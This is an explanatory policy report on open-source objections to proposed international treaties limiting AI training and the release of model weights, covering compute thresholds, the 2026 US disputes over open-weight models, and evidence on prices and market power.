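# Open-source objections to binding international limits on releasing AI model weights

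## What would a binding international limit on releasing weights forbid?

Since 2023, several groups that fear catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have drafted treaties to cap the size of AI models or put their development under international control. Such a treaty would end or narrow the common practice of publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Open-source developers and their allies object that such limits would shield large companies from competition, concentrate power, hold back safety research, violate the openness of science, restrict speech, require surveillance, and divide countries into those with advanced AI and those without. No such treaty exists, so they have made most of these arguments against national laws. Whether the arguments also apply to a treaty depends on what the drafts would forbid,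 and the drafts contain little about weights.

### Weights and openness

A language model is essentially a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes trillions. A training program starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, which takes thousands of specialised chips for the largest models. The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, and can also fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own data.

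A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers, and lets others use the model only through an app or a paid connection, has a closed model. If it publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it and change it. Open-source AI in the strict sense also requires publishing the code and enough about the training data for an outsider to study the model and rebuild it, but people often use the term loosely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code. Someone who downloads such a model can modify it but could not rebuild it from scratch.

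Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. Early in 2025 OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced models of comparable ability, but only DeepSeek published the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the lag was then about three months. A limit that covered only the most capable models of the day would soon cover open-weight models too.

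A company that finds a fault in a closed model can patch it, cut off a customer or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, people copy and repost them, and the developer cannot get them back. Anyone can undo the model's safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning it on new data. Özcan and colleagues also describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway.

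Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a very strict treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but even they concede that it is "not feasible" to stop people from using weights that have already been released. A regulator who wants to prevent that use therefore has to act before the release. The fact that a release cannot be undone does not make it harmful in itself, and Özcan and colleagues grant that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model as of July 2025.

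### Measuring a model by its training

Most drafts sort models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. Scher and colleagues illustrate the scale with a set of 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips, that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together, the chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 of them would perform 10^24 in under three hours.

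The drafts use training computation as a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict it before training. They rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. On that trend, a developer could match it a year later with about 10^24. A fixed threshold would therefore allow more capable models each year, so the drafts let officials lower it, and some also restrict research.

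### Kinds of limit

A treaty could keep weights from the public in several ways, but only a release ban has to mention publication. A release ban lets developers train a model above some threshold and sell access to it, but forbids them from posting the weights. It restricts only open developers, and is probably what most people picture when they hear of a limit on open weights.

A training cap applies earlier than a ban on release. States forbid anyone to train a model above a compute threshold, whatever the developer plans to do with it. This also ends the release of new models above the threshold, even if the agreement doesn't mention release. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, which exceeds it threefold, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which exceeds it about fivefold. Closed developers would face the same limit on new models, but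 could keep selling access to the ones they already had.

Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's approval before it deploys a model. The effect on open releases depends largely on whether publishing weights counts as deployment. If it does, a cautious regulator will probably require more of an open developer than of a closed one, because approval can't be undone once the weights are published.

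Security rules can also effectively forbid releasing weights, even if no one intends it, because a developer can hardly protect weights from theft while publishing them. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) find that many proposals would require developers above a threshold to protect their systems against intruders, partly because a thief who obtained the weights could remove the safety filters.

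A ban on publishing training methods would still allow developers to release weights. It would prevent them from releasing open-source AI in the strict sense, at least where the training code contains a banned method, because such a release must include that code.

### What the drafts contain

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit which holds that superintelligent AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their example agreement, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, and monitors every run above 10^22 FLOP. Developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before starting a monitored run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*,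 an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same thresholds but would let a developer proceed if the international agency did not respond within thirty days.

None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft forbids publishing weights. People could still download, run and share models that exist when the agreement takes effect, subject to the limits on large unmonitored groups of chips. They could also fine-tune those models without permission, using up to 10^22 FLOP. A developer who trained a new model within the limits could apparently publish its weights, since the articles don't restrict what happens to an approved model's weights afterwards. But no developer, open or closed, could train a new model above 10^24 FLOP unless the coalition's technical body granted an exception. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that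 threshold as of mid-2025.

Article VIII comes closest to a rule on publication. It would oblige states not to share banned research, including by publishing, teaching or hosting it. Banned research includes training methods that would greatly raise a general-purpose model's abilities or greatly cut the computation it needs, and methods for training across scattered machines outside monitored facilities. Weights are unusable without code that lays out the model's architecture, so posting a model whose architecture is itself a banned advance might amount to publishing the research. Scher and colleagues do not address this case.

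Their appendices add little. In a list of steps that governments could take now, they suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open model weights and evaluations, in connection with biological and similar weapons, but this is not part of the agreement. They also sketch what they call a hypothetical path to adoption in six stages, none of which includes a ban on release. In the second stage, the two governments would exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems, excluding weights and algorithms, and would notify each other before major training runs and deployments. Negotiated limits would follow in the third stage and the full agreement in the fourth.

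The oldest of the main drafts, and in one respect the harshest, is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023. Under its global compute cap, states would regulate AI systems above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24. The text does not mention weights, but it prohibits the "transfer, possession and use" of a system as well as its development. Posting the weights of a model above the cap is surely a transfer, and a person with a copy of DeepSeek-V3 on a hard drive would possess a prohibited system. The treaty makes no exception for models that already exist. It is hard to see how a state would enforce this against files that people have already copied around the world. The treaty's own example of stopping a dangerous model from spreading is withdrawing access through the developer's service, which works only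 for a closed model.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty. An international agency would have to approve deployments and new training runs above a certain size, such as one billion parameters (roughly, weights). Developers could exceed 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or the expected abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 only with a guarantee of safety. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft. PauseAI's proposal has no clause on weights, but developers would need a licence to release them if the agency treated publication as deployment. The group also wants states to consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms, and compares the means of enforcement to those used against illegal pornography.

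*A Narrow Path* is a 2024 plan from ControlAI, another advocacy group, written by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. It proposes policies in three phases. The first consists of national measures, including a licensing regime, intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second sets up international institutions, meant to keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states.

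The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, is the mildest of the group. It leaves the threshold to national AI safety institutes, which would also test models above it during development. States would have to pause any project whose risk the institutes judged unacceptable. The proposal has no clause on publishing weights, but it requires security audits of developers above the threshold, so an auditor could end up deciding whether they may publish.

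The table sets the thresholds side by side, with the time that the sixteen chips described above would need to reach each one.

| Training size (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | What begins above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 hours | Regulation under the 2023 treaty |
| 10^22 | 1 week | Monitoring and prior approval under Scher and colleagues |
| 10^23 | 10 weeks | Ban on further training of existing models under Scher and colleagues |
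| 10^24 | 2 years | Ban on new models under Scher and colleagues; ban on development, transfer, possession and use under the 2023 treaty |
| 10^25 | 20 years | Ban without a guarantee of safety under PauseAI |

National lawmakers have set higher thresholds, as Scholefield and colleagues observe. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required reports above 10^26. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also started at 10^26. The difference matters when applying arguments about SB 1047 to an international limit, because the bill would have regulated models only above a threshold a hundred times higher than the one at which the MIRI draft would prohibit them outright.

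### The law at the end of 2026

No treaty that limits the training or release of AI models is in force. Scher and colleagues, who propose one, acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no such limit. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories instead endorsed the development of open-source AI, though the United States and Britain did not sign. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the United States had no enforceable domestic framework specific to open-weight models. The EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers to put safeguards in place before release, because they can do so little afterwards.

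Three events in the autumn of 2026 brought binding limits closer to ordinary politics. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, November 2026). On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" but no common risk limits (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight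 (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026).

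## Who objects, and what have they said?

Hobbyists, academics, civil-liberties groups, start-ups and some of the world's largest companies have objected to limits on open weights. Their reasons differ, and few have mentioned a treaty. Most of their latest statements date from the summer of 2026, when American officials were considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

### Users, researchers and companies

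r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the website Reddit for people who run AI models on their own computers. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, asked what its members mean by openness, why they do or don't use open models, and how they solve problems together. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group the posts into 56 topics and picked 23 of these. One researcher then read and classified some of the most-discussed threads. They report the size of this sample inconsistently, as 134 posts with 2,270 comments in one passage and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another.

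Members disagreed about what counts as open. Lee and colleagues call those who defend a strict meaning of "open source" purists. Some purists insist that a release include everything needed to rebuild the model. Others apply the rules of software licences, which let a developer keep some components closed as long as users may substitute their own. Pragmatists accept any release that is useful to them, including weights alone. A treaty banning releases would probably deprive pragmatists of new models, but many purists don't consider those models open source anyway. Purists would probably lose more from a ban on publishing training methods, such as the one in the MIRI draft.

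Forum members said they used open models to get reliable performance, keep their data private, experiment, and avoid restrictions on what a model will discuss. They also complained that the software was hard to learn and that closed models often performed better. None of the study's three research questions concerned regulation, so it is evidence of what users value but doesn't measure opposition to a treaty.

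Researchers need the weights for their work. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which outsiders used open models to audit training data, make fine-tuning safer and find weaknesses in safeguards. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published the weights, code and data of its model GPT-NeoX-20B. But some academics are less enthusiastic. Lee and colleagues also cite David Widder and others, who argue that even with the most open release, most people lack the computing power to do their own development.

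Civil-liberties groups are concerned about free expression, privacy and the concentration of power. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, joined academics and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, in urging the US Commerce Secretary to protect openness in AI. Start-ups mostly want cheap models they can adapt. Some of the large firms that object publish models themselves, and others sell the chips or cloud services needed to run them.

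### From Mozilla's statement to Kimi K3

Mozilla had published an earlier objection, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Those who signed included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher. The signatories conceded that malicious people could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They rejected the idea that tight private control was the only way to prevent large-scale harm. No open-weight model matched OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, so the dangers of publishing a frontier model were still largely hypothetical.

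By June 2026 the American government was intervening directly in model releases, and had effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for security reasons. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, and Kevin Xu, a technology writer, feared that open models would be next. They wrote an op-ed for a general audience and published it in their own newsletters on 19 June after many media outlets had turned it down.

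Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue largely from the history of software. The free software movement began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1983, when students and researchers depended on programs that large corporations controlled. Open code later let students learn programming without paying for it and let founders build companies cheaply, including Facebook, whose first version ran on open code. The Linux operating system broke the dominance of Microsoft's Windows, and Lambert and Xu expect open-weight models to do the same to what they call the duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. They also warn that limits aimed at China would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

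The comparison with software is weaker on safety. Lambert and Xu repeat the saying that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow. But programmers find bugs by reading code, and nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights. Outsiders can still test an open model thoroughly, but this is a narrower advantage than being able to find flaws by reading. Lambert and Xu concede that the security implications of open models near the frontier are "worth monitoring".

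Such a model appeared within a month. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that one independent index ranked it third among all models and another second. Moonshot itself, however, said that it trailed the best closed models. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. A listing would have effectively barred American companies from using the models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

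Start-ups organised first. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on behalf of nearly 200 companies. The companies included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The founders asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. They wanted both strong American open-weight models and continued access to foreign ones (HSToday, *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*). Suhail Doshi, a member of the association who runs an AI infrastructure company, predicted that a ban would immediately ruin hundreds of companies.

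### The letter of 24 July

Two days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft also published. The signatories ask American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Like Lambert and Xu, they begin with open-source software, and then they make an economic case. Open weights, they argue, let a hospital or a small firm use an advanced model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition between developers lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI. Customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their needs, and avoid dependence on a single supplier.

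The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including loss of control and modified versions that are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent teams will find more faults than one company. They add that intruders can breach closed models, that these models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that each becomes a single point of failure if society relies on only a few of them.

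These objectors oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but not every possible rule. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but don't say what evidence would make a restriction timely. This omission is serious because a model's harms may first become clear after publication, when it is too late to withhold the weights. Someone who accepts their account of the risks could still want tests before release.

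The letter also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique. The signatories would deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrower legal and commercial measures. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

The list of signatories grew quickly. Huang's first post named 25 companies, according to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reported 32 companies and organisations on 24 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 signatories by 2 August, and the list on Microsoft's copy later passed 270. Most signatories are businesses, but Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation also signed.

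OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days of its publication, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). On 22 July, Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as allies against researchers, start-ups and advocates of open models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because, he argued, they discourage investment in frontier models. In reply, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) accused Ball of misunderstanding how markets create value.

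### Anthropic's position

Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models, did not sign. It also stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July with 37 members, The Next Web reported. That night Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement saying that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses.

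Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, a danger that would be the same whether or not it published the weights. To prevent this, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation. Amodei also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. Amodei thinks open weights may add to these risks, and proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

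Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but doubts that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

Amodei adds that testing "would need to be global" to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part, which makes the proposal relevant to a treaty. Amodei does not specify what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. If its developer were not allowed to release it, the proposal would be an international licensing system for the most capable models.

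Mike Masnick criticized the statement two days later in Techdirt (2026), a technology-policy blog. Masnick argues that if tests can detect dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. Masnick also expects mandatory testing to become a compliance exercise that only the largest companies can afford. Public scrutiny gets software flaws fixed sooner, and Masnick says Anthropic has offered little evidence that openness works differently in AI. Masnick adds that the company's warnings of danger also serve as marketing.

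In his point about distillation, Masnick misses part of Amodei's reasoning. Amodei proposed the crackdown to keep China's government from catching up, which a safety test would not do. Masnick may still be right that the crackdown would hurt cheaper rivals. The objection to testing is stronger, although Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. That exemption would help a small developer only while its models stay well behind the frontier, and open-weight developers are no longer far behind.

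### Commercial interests

Many of the companies in this dispute stand to gain from the policy they defend. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, explains that open models create more customers for Nvidia's chips as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend less on them. Replit, which sells services built on other companies' models, gets lower prices and more control from open models. OpenAI may fear that a government that bans Chinese models will also decide which models American companies can offer. Anthropic competes with open models, so it would benefit from restrictions on them.

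None of this settles whether the arguments are sound. Nvidia would sell more chips whether or not open models improved security, so its profits are no evidence either way. Interests matter more when a claim depends on a company's own word. For example, Doshi's prediction about ruined start-ups needs independent checking because he belongs to a group that was lobbying against the ban. A company's support counts for somewhat more when it goes against the company's interests, as Google's and OpenAI's appears to, although Techdirt notes that they joined only after their absence had become news. The volunteers on r/LocalLLaMA had mostly practical reasons to value open models, and many of those reasons don't depend on Nvidia's support.

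### From a national ban to a treaty

The start-ups and the signatories of the July letter were trying to stop the United States from acting alone, and part of their case depends on the limits being unilateral. The start-ups argued that barring American firms from downloading Chinese models would not stop the models from spreading in other markets, as The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* reports. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably fail to slow China, and Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans invite retaliation. If the United States and China accepted the same limits, neither would fall behind the other by obeying them or have the same reason to retaliate.

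The argument that other countries will overtake a country that restricts itself is much weaker against a treaty that binds them all, unless important countries stay out or cheat. China's intentions are unclear. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, find that the government is moving towards a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. This suggests that China might accept some limits. But they also describe open weights as a deliberate response to China's shortage of computing power, which gives China a reason to keep publishing them. On 24 July, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, 21 Asia-Pacific economies including the United States endorsed the development of open-source AI with strong security.

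The economic arguments against a national ban partly apply to a treaty. Under an American ban, a start-up in California would pay more for AI than a competitor in Singapore. A treaty that covered both countries would remove that disadvantage, but both companies would pay more. Users would also still lose new models that they could run privately and adapt.

The arguments about speech and power don't depend on whether other countries accept the same limits. If a person has a right to publish weights, bans in other countries don't give a government the authority to forbid it. The July letter does not mention free speech, so the speech objection comes from elsewhere in the open-source movement. The concern about concentrated power may grow under a treaty, because a worldwide release ban would leave nowhere to publish open models legally. When only one country bans them, developers elsewhere can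 still publish alternatives.

### Objections to a treaty itself

Some people oppose national bans on open weights but favour international action. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it in the same week that OpenAI joined the defence of open weights. The employees did not propose a cap, but their letter shows that a company's signature on the July letter defending open weights is poor evidence of what its staff think about a treaty.

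Few direct objections to a treaty come from organisations that publish models. One of the clearest is the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* by Nora Belrose, then a researcher at EleutherAI. Belrose argues against the kind of global pause that PauseAI and others advocate. Belrose puts the burden of proof on those who want a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies, and doubts that countries could establish one that achieved its aims. Belrose would oppose a pause even if they could, arguing that the global institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe.

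The objection about tyranny does not depend on the United States losing a race. Wider participation does not answer it and might make the danger worse, since people would have fewer places to go if the enforcers abused their power. Belrose states the danger in *AI pause will likely backfire* but refers readers to essays by Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope for the argument. The strength of the objection depends on what enforcement would involve, because a body that counts chips in large data centres needs far less power than one that searches home computers.

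A similar dispute arose over Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Each government would know where all the AI chips were, so neither would have to trust the other to keep the deal. Critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander rejects these descriptions in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, where he recalls a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley respond to ordinary regulatory proposals by insisting that only a world dictatorship could enforce them.

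Critics of the MIRI draft say that countries that refuse to join could build superintelligence while the members held back, and that this prospect would discourage others from joining. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that an agreement can work without every country, provided that its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This reply is more convincing for a training cap than for a release ban. A country outside the agreement would need thousands of scarce chips to train a frontier model, but once it had trained one, it could publish the weights worldwide with an internet connection.

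## Would the limits entrench large AI companies and concentrate power?

Objectors often fail to separate two claims. The economic claim is that limits on training or release protect the leading companies from competition, leaving customers with higher prices and fewer suppliers. The political claim is that whoever controls the only capable models gains power over citizens, and perhaps over governments. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a treaty that put all frontier models under a public authority would ruin the leading companies but still concentrate power, probably more than any company has.

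### Compliance costs and capture

Truth on the Market argues that banning open weights would give a few American firms "a legally protected moat". Rules that look neutral can also protect companies through regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the technology companies quickest to call for regulation often help to write it, and so obtain rules that keep competitors out. The risk is greatest where technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and the industry knows far more than its regulator, as in frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption. An official who wants to know whether a training method is dangerous will ask people who train models, many of whom work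 for the regulated companies.

The list of approved training techniques seems to be the part of the MIRI draft most vulnerable to regulatory capture. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on that list, which the coalition's technical body would maintain. A company whose methods were on the initial list would have an advantage over a newcomer with a different approach, and a good reason to oppose additions.

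A more familiar complaint is that fixed costs weigh more on a small firm than on a large one. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites an estimate that companies in the European Union spend up to $35,000 a year on complying with the AI Act, not counting certification. It describes this as manageable for established companies but a large barrier for start-ups. The sum is trivial, however, for a company training near the frontier. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the base model behind R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Analysts later doubted DeepSeek's cost claims, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper written at Italy's central bank. If the true cost was higher, compliance would be an even smaller share of it.

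Approval under the MIRI draft would be much harder on small developers because it begins at a low threshold. At the rate DeepSeek reported, a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost less than $20,000 in computing, which a university group can afford. Before starting, the group would have to give officials access to all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present, and either could refuse approval. A large company can keep a department to handle approvals. The procedure would be the same for closed and open start-ups, so the burden would fall on small developers in general, but many of them publish their weights.

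### Prices and market shares

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it, which is the main reason to expect open weights to lower prices. Taboga observes that no single vendor set the price of R1, so the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for it.

The best figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many competing models. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue analysed its data from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, the units of text providers use to measure usage. ITPro reports that they took roughly 96% of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models. According to a summary from MIT Sloan, open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and could quickly close the gap.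 Nagle and Yue estimated that shifting usage towards open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy.

The $25 billion that an objector could cite as the cost of a ban is a saving that customers were free to take in 2025 and mostly didn't. They paid eight times as much per token for closed models, presumably for reliability, for tools that fitted their existing systems, or to avoid the trouble of switching. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, suggests that customers used closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large volumes of lower-value work.

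Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 and 62% a year later, but 23% in the week of 20 July 2026. These models' traffic still grew nearly fortyfold over the eighteen months, because OpenRouter's total rose from about half a trillion tokens a week to 58 trillion. Some of the remaining traffic went to closed models from other companies, but the five models with the most tokens in June 2026 were all open-weight, according to a Mozilla study reported by Business Standard (2026).

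OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market in Nagle and Yue's data, and its customers can switch models more easily than most, so these figures may exaggerate the change elsewhere. Tokens are also a poor measure of market power. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found that such models had about a third of usage in 2026 but only 4% of revenue, so the leading companies have lost very little revenue even though they have lost much of the traffic on OpenRouter.

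Mozilla's study also found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years. It attributes much of the fall to open models, above all Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models, which forced competitors to cut prices in 2024. Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because better methods make models cheaper to run and closed developers undercut one another. Some closed models are also cheap substitutes. In July 2026, running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 on the open-weight Kimi K3 but only $640 on xAI's closed and slightly weaker Grok 4.5. Kimi K3 was still 29% cheaper to test than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% cheaper than Anthropic's Fable 5.

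### Dependence on a supplier

A customer who builds on a closed model also depends on the company behind it. Switching takes a lot of work because staff have set up tools, permissions and tests around one model, and past conversations don't easily move to another. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies to AI an older finding from economics that companies invest in winning such customers, then profit from them once they can't easily leave. Some customers leave anyway if the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

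On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government gave no details of the security concern in its letter. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers were to regain access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

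A company running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept working throughout the shutdown. The shutdown is good evidence that depending on a closed supplier is a practical risk, although in this case the supplier opposed the withdrawal. Open weights give less protection to the many customers who rent an open model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves, because a government can order the host to stop. Those customers could at least look for the same model at another host, perhaps in another country, which Fable's customers could not do.

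### What investors seem to expect

Financial markets offer another test, since investors lose money if they misjudge who will profit from AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. It tracks yields on US government bonds (the annual return to someone who buys at the current price) from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. Because these periods often overlapped, Björkegren splits each day's change in yield into a general trend and a contribution from each release within 15 trading days, then adds up the contributions of open and closed releases separately.

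Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. The difference of 27 to 30 basis points was statistically significant and did not depend on any single release. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in some tests Björkegren could not clearly distinguish it from the trend. Open models tend to be weaker, but neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the frontier explained the pattern. The rise did not differ meaningfully between Chinese and other open models.

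Opponents of a release ban could find support in Björkegren's suggestion that open models may lead a wider range of firms to invest in AI, for instance by training their own versions or building their own computing clusters. If those firms borrow to do so, yields rise. On this reading, a release ban would leave fewer firms investing in AI. But economic theory also predicts higher long-term interest rates if people come to think extinction is more likely, because they have less reason to save for a future that may not arrive. Björkegren mentions that explanation too, so a supporter of the MIRI draft could cite the same rise in yields as a warning about open weights.

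Share prices are more direct evidence, because a company shielded from competition should be worth more. One study found that in 2023 and 2024 the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Over the whole sample, however, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases, and many of the results were not statistically significant. The study is decent evidence that investors treat open and closed releases differently, but it only weakly supports the claim that they expect open models to hurt the largest companies.

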